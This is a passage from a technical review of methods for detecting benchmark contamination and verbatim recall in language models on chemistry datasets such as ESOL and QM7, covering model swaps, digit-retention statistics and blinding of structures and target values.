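A baseline with no language model isn't pretrained on papers or patents that might contain the answers, so $L_g$ is zero as long as the researchers keep test items out of its training set. This makes it useful as $g$ in the comparison of gaps, but it is less informative as a direct replacement because it also lacks the language model's prior chemical knowledge. A specialised network trained on USPTO reactions may also lose more accuracy on recent chemistry than a general language model does. The gap between the two would then widen on the unseen reactions and hide real leakage.

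For a system like T-Rex, the most informative substitute may be a simple program that lists a molecule's functional groups, rings and atoms in fixed sentences. Its text would be accurate and could not contain anything memorised from a patent. If the re-ranker did as well with this text as with ChatGPT's, leakage would not be needed to explain the gain, and ChatGPT would not be needed to produce it.

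### ChemToolAgent and the retrained model

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a substitute much closer to the original. Their agent, also called ChemToolAgent, gives GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet access to 29 tools. Two of these predict reactions through an IBM service, and outsiders don't know exactly what its models were trained on. The models use a known design, the Molecular Transformer. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, a team including Yu and Baker had retrained this design using only the benchmark's training set. Yu and colleagues argue that if the IBM models had memorised test reactions, ChemToolAgent should do much better than the retrained version.

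ChemToolAgent scored 78% with GPT-4o and 80% with Claude on predicting reaction products, and the retrained model scored 78%. All three scored 42% on retrosynthesis. Yu and colleagues conclude that "if data leakage exists, it is minimal".

This design is better than the MolT5 swap because the two models share an architecture and the substitute's training data are known. The retrosynthesis score is also unlikely to come from the language models' own memory, since both scored 0% without tools. But each task had only 50 test items, so one answer changes a score by 2 points, and the 42% in retrosynthesis is 21 correct answers. If ChemToolAgent and the retrained model differed on ten of the 50 reactions, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 12 points either side of zero. The result rules out widespread memorisation, but leakage could still have raised the score by 5 or even 10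 points.

The two models could also score equally because leakage raised the IBM model's score. Its training data may suit this benchmark less well than the benchmark's own training set does, and memorised reactions could have made up the difference. To check this, a researcher could run both models on the full test set and on reactions published after the IBM model's training ended. If the IBM model matched the retrained one on the test set but did worse on the newer reactions, leakage would be the likely reason.

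## Asking the model for the published values

Mention audits, identifier removal and model swaps are indirect tests for data leakage. A more direct test is to ask the model for a benchmark's published values and count how many it reproduces exactly. This works best for measured numbers, because a model can rarely predict the third digit of a measurement from chemical knowledge alone. In March 2026, Busch and colleagues found almost no verbatim recall of ESOL's solubilities in nine commercial models. In October, they found much more in newer models, one of which reproduced more than a third of the values.

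### Why a small error does not show recall

A model can predict a property well without having seen the values. The March study included a set of antiviral potencies, which measure how strongly compounds inhibit a coronavirus enzyme. These were published too late for the nine models to have trained on them. GPT-4.1 mini's answers still correlated with the measurements at 0.70, although none matched a value to three digits. On ESOL, even a linear model that only counts the atoms of each element reached a correlation of 0.88 after training on 1,000 molecules, almost as high as the best language model's 0.89 with no solved examples.

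A large error doesn't rule out recall either. GPT-5 gave atomic weights correctly to three digits 94.1% of the time, but the correlation between its answers and the true weights was only 0.67, presumably because a few answers were far off.

Exact matches are better evidence, and it's possible to estimate how many to expect without recall. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the published values come in steps of $\delta$. The model then hits the exact value by luck with probability

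$$P \approx \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For a log solubility between −1 and −10, the third digit is the second decimal, so $\delta$ is 0.01. A model with a typical error of 1 log unit should match about 0.4% of the values, and a very good one with an error of 0.4 should match about 1%. A model that matches 20% is almost certainly recalling some of the values.

This reasoning fails for quantities that a model can calculate. Busch and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models got molecular weights almost perfectly right from SMILES strings. An exact match on a molecular weight would show only that the model can add up atomic weights.

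### Counting the digits that match

Busch and colleagues count a prediction as an exact match if its first three significant digits agree with the published value. They score only values published with at least three digits, because a match on a value like "0.9" is weak evidence of memorisation.

The exact-match rate rises with accuracy, because a better model gets the first digit right more often. They therefore also measure digit retention, which is the share of predictions matching a value to a given number of digits that also match the next digit. If $m_k$ predictions match the first $k$ digits, then

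$$R_{21} = \frac{m_2}{m_1}, \qquad R_{32} = \frac{m_3}{m_2}.$$

If the published solubility value is −2.12, a model that estimates it and gets the −2 right has roughly a one in ten chance of also getting the first decimal right, and then the same chance for the second. A model that has memorised the value gets every digit right. Retention from one digit to the next should therefore be near 10% without recall and near 100% with it.

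The 10% floor assumes that all ten digits are equally common. If $p_d$ is the share of values whose second digit is $d$, two unrelated values share that digit with probability

$$C_2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} p_d^2.$$

The retention expected without recall is 10.2% for ESOL and 13.1% for the atomisation energies in QM7. The QM7 figure is higher because some second digits are much more common than others, so retention of 13% on QM7 would not be evidence of recall.

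The models' second-digit retention on QM7 was higher still, at 17.8%. Busch and colleagues trace this mostly to Gemini 2.5 Pro and attribute it to clustering in the values. A rough estimate of each molecule's energy would also raise retention, because QM7's energies run from about −500 to −2,500 kcal/mol and such an estimate will often get the hundreds right as well as the thousands. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the nine models whose QM7 answers correlated well with the true values. Its retention fell to 7.4% at the third digit, whereas a memorised value would have kept matching.

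The same effect makes second-digit retention a weaker test for accurate models on ESOL. If the errors are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.3 log units, a model with no recall would keep the second digit about 17% of the time. Third-digit retention would stay close to 10%, so it is the safer test.

### The March results and their controls

The March study tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, each in three sizes. For ESOL, Busch and colleagues told the model that it was an expert chemist who knew the Delaney dataset "very well", gave it a SMILES string and asked for the measured solubility in that dataset. They asked each question five times. The positive controls were 41 atomic weights from IUPAC, the body that sets chemical standards, and 45 boiling points from Wikipedia. The antiviral potencies were the negative control.

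| Values | Three-digit matches | Match rate | Second-digit retention | Third-digit retention | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 130 of 39,240 | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.78 |
| Lipophilicity | 82 of 25,200 | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.39 |
| QM7 | 72 of 44,955 | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.01 |
| Antiviral (unseen) | 52 of 41,130 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.37 |
| Boiling points (known) | 778 of 1,845 | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% | 0.88 |
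| Atomic weights (known) | 1,769 of 1,845 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 1.00 |

The results for the three benchmarks are similar to those for the unseen data and very different from those for the memorised data. For boiling points, the match rate also ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5 nano to 75.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Busch and colleagues conclude that the low benchmark rates are "true negatives". I think that's a little too strong, because the controls only show that the test catches very familiar values. Atomic weights and common boiling points appear as plain text on many pages, while benchmark values mostly circulate as data files. Busch and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why the models recall the former and not the latter. But a model could remember a data file too faintly for this prompt to bring it out. A benchmark file known to be in a model's training data would be a closer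 positive control, though this requires a model with an open corpus.

The negative control is also less reliable for newer models. The organisers of the antiviral competition released their training data in January 2025 and the full set that March, so later models may well have been trained on the values.

### Working through the ESOL counts

The published rates allow a rough reconstruction of the ESOL result. Nine models each gave 4,360 scored predictions, or 39,240 in total. If all the counts cover the same predictions, the retention rates imply that about 9,900 matched the first digit and about 1,070 matched two. Of those, 130 matched all three.

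At the 10% floor, 107 of the 1,070 two-digit matches would also match to three digits by chance. There were 130 three-digit matches, and the excess of 23 is less than 0.1% of all predictions. The overall three-digit match rate of 0.33% is also close to the 0.4% expected from a model with a typical error of 1 log unit. Even if all 130 matches were recalled, they would be far too few to explain a median correlation of 0.78.

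A small amount of recall in the larger models is still possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 kept the third digit 13% to 15% of the time. Together they had 85 exact matches, compared with about 59 expected by chance. But the five repetitions used the same molecules, so chance matches on a few of them could account for most of the excess. I also picked out these four models after looking at the results.

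An earlier version of the paper reported no three-digit matches in 18,000 predictions on ESOL. The revised rate would give about 60, so the earlier count was probably wrong. Researchers who find a match rate well below chance should check the scoring before taking it as evidence against memorisation.

### More models, more reasoning and more recall

In September, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (*Molecular Déjà Vu*, 2026) extended the audit to 22 frontier models and 12 benchmarks. They found verbatim recall in more than half the models on five of the benchmarks, but only in isolated cases on the other seven.

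The October study reuses this screen. The researchers give a model the dataset's name and ask for each molecule's published value to three significant figures. They calculate the retention floor from the published values alone, then flag a combination of model and dataset if the model's retention is significantly above that floor. They correct for the number of tests because 22 models on 12 datasets give 264 combinations. Without the correction, a 5% threshold would flag about 13 combinations by chance even if no model recalled anything.

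The September study ran each experiment at two reasoning levels, with the same molecules and prompt. The higher level produced 89% more flags, so a screen run only at the lower level would have missed at least 47% of the cases found at the higher one ($0.89/1.89$). One plausible reason is that a model that reasons for longer can first identify the compound from its SMILES string, then recall the value under the compound's name. That would fit Saadi and Wang's finding that models often store facts under a drug's name and can't retrieve them from its structure.

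In October, Busch and colleagues applied the screen to seven newer models. It flagged six of them on ESOL and none on lipophilicity, the antiviral potencies or a set of measurements for an enzyme called BACE-1. The table gives the share of 113 ESOL values that each model reproduced exactly, along with the model's typical error in a separate prediction task. "Recalled" molecules are the 63 whose values at least one of the seven models reproduced, and the other 50 are those whose values no model reproduced.

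| Model | Exact matches | Flagged | Error on recalled molecules | Error on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.2% | Yes | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.5% | Yes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.6% | Yes | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.4% | Yes | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.6% | Yes | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8% | Yes | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.7% | No | 0.72 | 0.92 |
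| TabPFN (no language model) | – | – | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Accuracy can't explain these match rates. Sonnet 5.5 matched 42 of the 113 values, but with an error of 0.40 it should have matched about one by luck.

A model that the screen doesn't flag may still have memorised some of the published values. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, gave three exact matches, which is more than would usually be expected by chance but too few for the screen to flag. A test of this size can miss a model that recalls 2% or 3% of a benchmark.

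### What may have changed since March

The March and October studies differ in several ways at once.

Both prompts named the dataset and told the model that it knew the dataset very well, so naming the dataset can't be the reason. October's prompt also asked for three significant figures, but rounding can't have hidden much recall in March. A model that remembered −2.12 and rounded it to −2.1 would have lost the exact match but kept the second digit, and second-digit retention in March was only 10.8%.

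The scoring also changed in October. ESOL's values are logarithms and mostly negative, but some models answered with a plain concentration. If a model gave a positive number for a compound with a negative published value, the researchers now read it as mol/L and took the logarithm. Without this rule, Sonnet 5.5's match rate drops from 37.2% to 31.0%, so the rule explains little of the change in match rate. The correlation falls much more, from 0.94 to 0.27. A model that has memorised a third of the values can therefore seem poor at estimating solubility because it mixed up the units.

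Match rates rose between successive Google and OpenAI models, so the rise did not come only from adding Anthropic's models, which were absent in March. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 0.64% of the values in March, and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 12.4% in October. GPT-5 matched 0.37% in March, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched 19.5% in October.

That leaves the models themselves and how much they reason. The March prompt asked for a bare number, and the September comparison shows that models can recall more when they reason more. It's hard to tell how much the October models reasoned. No reasoning tokens were reported for Sonnet 5.5 at any setting, but Anthropic's models can write their reasoning into the visible answer. Newer models may also have been trained on more copies of ESOL, or retained more of their training data.

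The September study isolates the effect of the reasoning setting, but none of these results distinguishes the effect of newer training data from that of better memory for the same data. A useful next experiment would give both generations of models the March and October prompts, with the same molecules and matched reasoning levels. If the older models are still available, this could at least show how much of the change comes from the prompt.

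### What the recalled values were worth

Reciting a value on request doesn't prove that the model uses it when making predictions. The October study allows a rough test, because the errors in the table come from a different prompt. That prompt contained 976 solved examples and a request for a prediction with an uncertainty, and it named the property but not the dataset.

All the models did better on the recalled molecules, but so did TabPFN, a general-purpose model for small tables that can't have memorised any solubilities. Its error on the other molecules was 1.3 times its error on the recalled ones, so the recalled molecules are easier to predict. For the four language models with the most exact matches, the ratio was 1.9 to 2.4. These higher ratios suggest that the four models also used recalled values in the task.

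This gives a rough estimate of how much the recall was worth. If Sonnet 5.5 had gained only as much on the recalled molecules as TabPFN did, its error there would have been about 0.32 instead of 0.20. Its error over all 113 molecules would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{63 \times 0.32^2 + 50 \times 0.40^2}{113}} \approx 0.36,$$

compared with an actual 0.31. TabPFN's was 0.56. Sonnet 5.5's lead would have shrunk from 0.25 to 0.20, so verbatim recall accounts for about a fifth of it. The true share of leakage, $L$, could be larger, since this calculation treats any approximate memory of the other 50 values as skill.

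The screen flagged both Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but their ratios were no higher than TabPFN's. They may have memorised too few of the 63 values for the effect to show, or they may not have used the ones they had memorised.

Sonnet 5.5 also answered more consistently for the recalled molecules, giving the same prediction in all three repeated calls for 38% of them, compared with 18% of the others. Its stated uncertainties were also smaller for the recalled molecules, though its errors on them were smaller still. Neither consistency nor stated uncertainty is reliable enough to identify individual recalled values.

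The task's instructions can also suppress recall. In March, the main benchmark prompt instructed the model to find similar molecules and report a weighted average of their values. A model that follows this instruction can't return a memorised value exactly. When Busch and colleagues used this kind of prompt on the boiling points and atomic weights, exact matches became much rarer. With a simpler prompt and 30 solved examples, the models matched 61.1% of the boiling points, up from 42.2% with no examples. The examples may have shown them which kind of value to look for.

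Unequal recall also distorts comparisons between models. When the September study suppressed recall, the models' errors moved closer together in relative terms, so part of a model's lead on a memorised benchmark comes from better recall.

### Exam questions

Digit retention doesn't work for questions in words. Baranwal and Vyas (2026), in *ChemPro*, tried four other tests with GPT-4o on a benchmark of about 4,100 school-level chemistry questions, many from Indian textbooks and entrance exams.

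1. In prefix completion, the model receives the start of a question and continues it. A continuation close in meaning to the real ending suggests that it has seen the question.
2. In the paraphrase test, the model answers a reworded question. Baranwal and Vyas treat a near-identical solution as a sign of possible exposure.
3. In content modification, they change a number, unit or formula and measure how much the solution changes.
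4. In reverse engineering, they write a new question about the same concept and look for similar answers, or for signs that the model recognises the question.

They report "approximately 8% potential exposure" across the four tests, which would be about 330 questions. That figure is hard to interpret because they don't break it down by test or report results for questions that GPT-4o can't have seen.

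Prefix completion is the closest to a real recall test, but exam questions are formulaic. Anyone who reads "Calculate the number of moles in" can guess roughly how the question ends. A completion that reproduces the question's exact numbers would be much stronger evidence of memorisation than one with a similar meaning.

The other tests have a more basic problem, because a good chemist would fail them. Baranwal and Vyas treat an unchanged solution to a reworded question as a sign of rote memory, but a student who understands the material would also give the same solution. They treat a large change in the solution after a small edit as another sign, but if the edit doubles a quantity, the right answer may well double. A model that keeps giving the old answer after such an edit would be stronger evidence of memorisation. A better test would compare accuracy on the original and modified questions,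 since a model that relies on memorised answers should do worse on the modified ones.

Baranwal and Vyas also argue that the hardest questions, from exams held between 2020 and 2024, resist memorisation because they need several steps of reasoning, but a model that has memorised the final answer can skip those steps.

### Recall of public statistics

Economists and climate scientists face a similar problem with published series of numbers. *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) gave models the name of a series and a month, and asked for the value. Claude Opus 4.7's answers for monthly US stock market returns had a correlation of 0.99 with the published values, and 60% were within a quarter of a percentage point of them. The models did far worse on five related but less famous series from the same library.

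Kotawala also asked the models for series that don't exist. Three Anthropic models refused all 180 of these requests, while five models from other companies gave a number in 295 of 300. Responses varied by company rather than by model ability, so whether a model gives a number is weak evidence of what it remembers.

In the most useful experiment for chemists, Kotawala trained a small open model on invented monthly values. After five mentions of each value in the training text, the model's written answers had almost no correlation with the true values. But when Kotawala compared the probabilities the model assigned to several candidate values, the true one ranked first 67% of the time, against 20% by chance. In the clearest run, the true value ranked first for 29 of 30 months, but the model wrote it for only five. After 20 mentions, the model wrote all 30 correctly.

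So a model can store a value without producing it on request, and most commercial services don't give outsiders the probabilities needed to check. This supports the argument by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that detected recall is only a lower bound on memorisation. It is also another reason for caution about the March result on ESOL, although fine-tuning a small model is very different from training a commercial one.

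Kotawala then tested whether recall affects other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated market sentiment for each month from the date alone, and its ratings correlated with actual returns at 0.74. When Kotawala controlled for the returns the model recalled, the correlation fell to 0.02. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recalled returns are almost identical to the real ones. Controlling for them would also remove any correlation that came from what the model had learned from news reports about good and bad months.

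Memorised values may help little on some tasks. *Distributional Readout* reports that when the prompt doesn't show two values, models often fail to pick the larger one, even if they can reproduce both accurately. Accuracy rose above 90% when the prompt included both values. If the same holds in chemistry, a model that has memorised ESOL may still be poor at choosing the more soluble of two compounds. A recall test would then overstate the leakage in a benchmark built on such comparisons.

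### Recall that the question does not bring out

A refusal can completely hide what a model has memorised. In Kotawala's tests, a one-line instruction discouraging the model from giving historical values stopped it answering direct questions about market returns. A company could add a similar instruction to its service without telling users, and a recall test would then find nothing. Researchers should report refusals separately, not as wrong answers. Some models may also refuse for unrelated reasons. In the October study's prediction task, OpenAI's services declined some prompts on policy grounds, mostly ones about antiviral compounds.

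A model may also recall a published value other than the one in the benchmark. Many compounds have more than one published solubility, and an exact-match test doesn't count a figure recalled from another source, even though remembering it still improves the model's prediction. Checking answers against several databases would catch some of these cases.

The model may also recall the value of the wrong item. When Kotawala's small model ranked a false value first, that value usually belonged to a neighbouring month. The chemical equivalent would be giving an isomer's solubility, which is often close to the right value but has different digits. A researcher could look for this by comparing wrong answers with the published values of each molecule's closest relatives. Comparing them with all 1,128 compounds in ESOL wouldn't work, because many plausible numbers would match one by chance.

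A system like T-Rex predicts reactants, so its answers have no digits to count. But patents also contain numbers that chemistry can't predict exactly, such as yields, quantities and melting points. A researcher could ask the language model for these and measure retention in the same way. In one of T-Rex's published examples, ChatGPT happened to give a melting point, which was about 140 °C too high. One wrong value means little, and even several hundred wouldn't show that the model hadn't retained the reactants, which are easier to memorise than yields. But if the model reproduced the yields of many test reactions, it would be very hard to argue that the patents weren't in its training data.

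## Disguising the structures and the target values

A model that can reproduce published values may not use them in its predictions, so blinding tests the prediction task itself. In graded steps, the researcher hides the property name, the chemical context, the structures or the original values and measures how the score changes. A model can make little use of a memorised solubility if it can't identify the molecule or interpret the numbers.

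The alias and blind prompts in reaction optimisation are based on the same idea, but they mainly change labels and descriptions. In their March study, Busch and colleagues also disguised the molecular structures and the target values.

### The six levels

The prompts for ESOL change as follows.

| Level | Task in the prompt | How the prompt shows a molecule | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chemist predicts log solubility | Name and SMILES | Original |
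| 2 | A chemist predicts a property "related to solubility" | Name and SMILES | Inverted, rescaled to 0–100 |
| 3 | A chemist predicts a "molecular property" | Name and SMILES | Original |
| 4 | A chemist predicts a "molecular property" | Name and SMILES | Inverted, rescaled to 0–100 |
| 5 | A machine learning model predicts a "sample property" | SMILES with substituted characters, no name | Original |
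| 6 | A machine learning model predicts a "sample property" | SMILES with substituted characters, no name | Inverted, rescaled to 0–100 |

Phenol shows how the disguise works. Its SMILES is `Oc1ccccc1`, and replacing `O` with `B`, `c` with `A` and `1` with `r` gives `BArAAAAAr`. The value changes by the formula

$$y' = 100 \times \frac{y_{\max} - y}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}.$$

If the solubilities ran from −11 to 1, phenol's −0.82 would become $100 \times 1.82/12 \approx 15.2$. The least soluble compound gets 100 and the most soluble gets 0. This reverses the order of the values but keeps their relative spacing, so a model that has learned the relationship equally well gets a correlation of the same size with the opposite sign. Busch and colleagues therefore compare the absolute values of the correlations.

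The substituted strings printed in the paper don't all follow one rule. Benzene's ring carbons become `a` while phenol's become `A`, and toluene's methyl carbon gets the same `A` as its ring carbons. These strings may only be illustrations, but if the real substitution merged symbols in this way, it would destroy some of the structural information as well as hiding it.

At every level, the model first analyses 60 solved examples and then follows an eight-step guide that ends in a weighted average of similar molecules' values. In the runs with 1,000 examples, the other 940 appear in a plain list. Because the steps stay the same, a fall in performance is less likely to come from a worse prompt.

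The method needs a task that a model can learn from examples. It wouldn't work on the text-writing stage of T-Rex, because ChatGPT couldn't describe a molecule identified only as `BArAAAAAr`.

### Results with 1,000 examples

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how much the effect depends on the dataset. The table gives the size of the correlation with a 95% interval. The last row is for a simple regression on how often each character occurs in a SMILES string.

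| Level | ESOL | Lipophilicity | QM7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) | 0.72 (0.62–0.81) | 0.68 (0.56–0.80) |
| 2 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.57 (0.41–0.71) | 0.71 (0.62–0.80) |
| 3 | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) | 0.65 (0.54–0.74) | 0.66 (0.53–0.78) |
| 4 | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) | 0.53 (0.39–0.65) | 0.75 (0.67–0.82) |
| 5 | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | 0.42 (0.29–0.55) | 0.65 (0.54–0.75) |
| 6 | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | 0.35 (0.22–0.48) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) |
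| Character counts | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

On Lipophilicity, full blinding halved the correlation, which fell by 0.37 (interval 0.25 to 0.50). GPT-5's correlation fell by a similar amount, 0.40 (0.23 to 0.54). Eight of the nine models did worse at level 6 than at level 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell by only 0.03 on ESOL (the paper also gives 0.04) and did not fall on QM7.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on QM7 after blinding. Its correlation rose from about 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6, a gain of 0.38 with an interval of 0.17 to 0.54.

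Busch and colleagues ran each configuration only twice, with 150 test molecules, and got the intervals by resampling those molecules. The median interval was 0.13 wide for ESOL, 0.30 for Lipophilicity and 0.27 for QM7, so most small differences between models or levels mean little. A model scoring best at a level other than level 1 is also weak evidence that blinding helped. If all six levels were equally good and differed only by noise, at least one of the other five would beat level 1 about five times in six.

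To find smaller effects, they counted how many of the 27 combinations of model and dataset moved in the same direction. Performance was worse at level 5 than at level 1 in 21 of them, and the average decline over all 27 was 0.086 ($p = 0.003$). Hiding only the property name, at level 3, had no consistent effect ($p = 0.50$).

These p-values overstate the evidence because they treat the combinations as independent. The nine models come from three families and all see the same examples, and the choice of examples can shift every model's results in the same direction. In the October study by Busch and colleagues, all seven language models did worse on the antiviral potencies with 60 examples than with 30 in one random draw of examples, but none did in the other two draws. The large falls on Lipophilicity don't depend on counting combinations, because their own intervals exclude zero, but a repeat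 with other examples would make them more convincing.

### Blinding values that the models had memorised

A change in correlation doesn't show whether a model can still retrieve a memorised value. To find out, Busch and colleagues blinded their positive controls, the boiling points and atomic weights that the models could already recite. They used prompts with about 30 solved examples, ten repetitions and a direct request for a number. The table shows retention for the second digit, where chance is about 10%.

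| Level | Boiling points, exact matches | Boiling points, retention | Atomic weights, exact matches | Atomic weights, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1% | 87% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 52% | 40.5% | 77% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 83% | 97.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 27% | 3.0% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% | – | – |
| 6 | 0.3% | 13% | – | – |

Hiding the property name barely affected recall. Retention for boiling points fell only from 87% to 83%, presumably because the models could infer the property from the examples. A list that pairs ethanol with 78 and water with 100, for instance, is recognisable as boiling points without a label. Only GPT-5 nano lost its recall completely at this level.

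Rescaling the values did more than disguising the structures, but strong models could partly undo it, because two remembered examples are enough to work out a linear rescaling. Suppose a model remembers that phenol's log solubility is −0.82 and benzene's is −1.52, and the prompt lists them as 15.2 and 21.0. From phenol to benzene, the listed value rises by 5.8 while the true value falls by 0.70, or about 8.3 points per log unit. If the model also remembers toluene as −1.98, it can calculate that toluene's disguised value is about 24.8.

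Gemini 2.5 Flash had 79% retention on the boiling points at level 2 and 56% at level 4, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 nano fell to zero at level 2. Rescaling can therefore make comparisons between models less fair, because it stops the weaker models from using memorised values while the strongest can still use many of them.

Recall fell to chance level only when the structures were disguised as well. The interval for retention was 10% to 27% at level 5 and 7% to 20% at level 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model clearly above chance at level 5, and none was at level 6. With only 45 compounds, the test could still have missed a little recall. The researchers couldn't run these two levels on the atomic weights, because each element appears only once and nothing would connect its disguised symbol with the other examples.

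Busch and colleagues attribute this result to the disguised structures, but levels 5 and 6 also remove the names and every mention of chemistry. Removing the names may matter a great deal, because Saadi and Wang found that models often can't retrieve a fact from a drug's SMILES even when they can match the SMILES to the drug's name.

If the March models stored boiling points under common names, removing the names could have blocked most of the recall even with the SMILES left intact. Testing this would require a prompt with ordinary SMILES, no names and the same chemical wording, and that condition is missing. Another version could keep the names and disguise only the SMILES, to check whether the names alone are enough for recall.

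### When a model sees through the disguise

In September, Busch and colleagues tried to stop models from recalling the data in their most contaminated cases. The strongest models sometimes still recognised the data when given transformed SMILES with the original labels, a combination much like level 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise still showed a small amount of recall in March, so a newer model's level-5 score may still include memorised values.

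A fixed substitution is easy to attack because it hides what each symbol means but not where it recurs. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) applies similar substitutions to ordinary text to measure how well models learn from examples. It defines such a cipher as a mapping from each token (a word or part of a word) to another. In the string `BArAAAAAr`, the two `r`s still mark out six symbols, as the ring digits do in phenol's SMILES. If a model identified this as a ring of six carbons, it could read `A` as carbon and `r` as a ring mark in every other string. It could also check this against the original target values. If it has memorised phenol's solubility as −0.82 and that number appears next to the string, `B` is probably oxygen.

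Using a different substitution for every molecule would remove this clue, but it would also make the examples nearly useless, because `A` might be carbon in one string and chlorine in the next. The trade-off exists because a SMILES string is both a label that can trigger recall and the input from which the model has to predict. It doesn't arise in the same way for identifiers that carry no useful structure, such as the arbitrary ligand numbers in an alias prompt.

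Masking can fail in economics too. Besides the Ethan Allen call, GPT-4o identified the company in every masked earnings call that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and it gave the exact quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's. They add that a model that fails to name the company may still use memorised information about the industry or the period. Similarly, a model that fails to decode a disguised SMILES string may still use memorised chemical data.

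### A rule that is harder to undo

Because two remembered values can reveal a straight-line rescaling, Busch and colleagues also tried a curve. They first rescaled each ESOL value to a number $u$ between 0 and 1, then calculated

$$\tilde{y} = 50\,[\sin(4\pi u) + 1].$$

This makes two full waves over the range of solubilities. Compounds at $u = 1/8$ and $u = 5/8$ both get 100, although their solubilities differ by half the range, and a compound at $u = 3/8$ gets 0. The new target's correlation with the real solubilities was only about −0.19.

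| Model | Level | Straight-line rescaling | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A simple method that averages the values of the most similar molecules fell from 0.81 to 0.49, so the wave is harder to predict for any method that works from structure. All three language models stayed above 0.49 at every level tested.

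The paper treats 0.19 as the most that recall could achieve here, which is too low. A model that remembered the real solubilities of the 1,000 examples could compare them with the new values, find the wave pattern and convert any other remembered value. Doing this in a prompt would be much harder than finding a straight line, but it's possible. The level-6 results are better evidence, because the structures were also disguised and the models still reached 0.63 to 0.70. They must have learned a good deal from the examples.

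### What a plain character count can do

Accurate predictions on disguised data would not show that the models were reasoning about chemistry. The regression in the last row of the first results table uses only the number of times each character occurs in a string. Giving every character its own substitute relabels these counts without changing them, so it doesn't affect the regression. Rescaling the target values changes only the units and sign of the regression's predictions.

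No language model clearly beat this regression under full blinding. On ESOL, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than the regression (0.93 against 0.89), but the regression's score depends on which 150 molecules were in the test set. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 scored lower than the regression, at 0.86 and 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored lower than the regression on Lipophilicity (0.35 against 0.40) and QM7 (0.71 against 0.90).

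Busch and colleagues take high performance that survives blinding, as on ESOL, to indicate "robust reasoning", but on the ordinary benchmark it is weak evidence of that. Larger molecules with more carbon and chlorine tend to dissolve poorly in water, and, as the regression indicates, a model can pick up much of that from the length and make-up of a disguised string. The wave results do suggest that the models can learn something more complicated than a weighted count, because a straight-line regression should do badly on such a target.

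It also doesn't show that the original score was free of leakage. A model could recall published values when it recognises the molecules and fall back on a simple pattern when it doesn't. If the pattern works nearly as well as recall, the two scores will be close. This is a practical concern for current models on ESOL, where the October screen flagged six of seven for recall. Claude Sonnet 5.5's typical error on ESOL barely changed between 30 and 976 examples, from 0.30 to 0.29 log units. TabPFN, which had no memorised solubilities to draw on, improved from 0.97 to 0.51. The March result is weak evidence of how much accuracy models like Sonnet 5.5 would lose if their ESOL prompts were blinded.

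### What a fall in the score can mean

A fall between levels 1 and 6 can come from several sources. If $S_1$ and $S_6$ are the two scores, then

$$S_1 - S_6 = R + K + H - M,$$

where $R$ is the loss of memorised answers, $K$ the loss of legitimate chemical knowledge, $H$ the effect of making the task harder, and $M$ the benefit of hiding knowledge that misled the model. The experiment measures only the total. This is a rough way to keep the effects apart, since they can also influence one another.

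Busch and colleagues attribute the fall in performance on Lipophilicity to contamination or shallow heuristics in one passage and to reliance on general knowledge in another. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because neither the March test nor the October screen found verbatim recall on that dataset.

The October learning curves support the same conclusion. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5's typical error on lipophilicity was 0.60, about half of TabPFN's 1.17. Going from 30 to 1,000 examples reduced the language models' errors by 18% to 37%, compared with 46% to 48% for TabPFN and Chemprop, a neural network for molecules. The language models started with useful knowledge and had less left to learn. Busch and colleagues conclude that the models had learned about lipophilicity in general but had not memorised this dataset's values. Approximate recall could produce a similar curve,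 so the evidence favours general knowledge but doesn't prove it.

Some of the fall must also come from the harder task. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.15 on Lipophilicity between levels 1 and 2, where it could still see the names and structures and knew roughly which property the numbers described. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because the intervals at those levels are wider. The model may have recognised the original values, or it may reason better about lipophilicity on the usual scale than on a reversed one.

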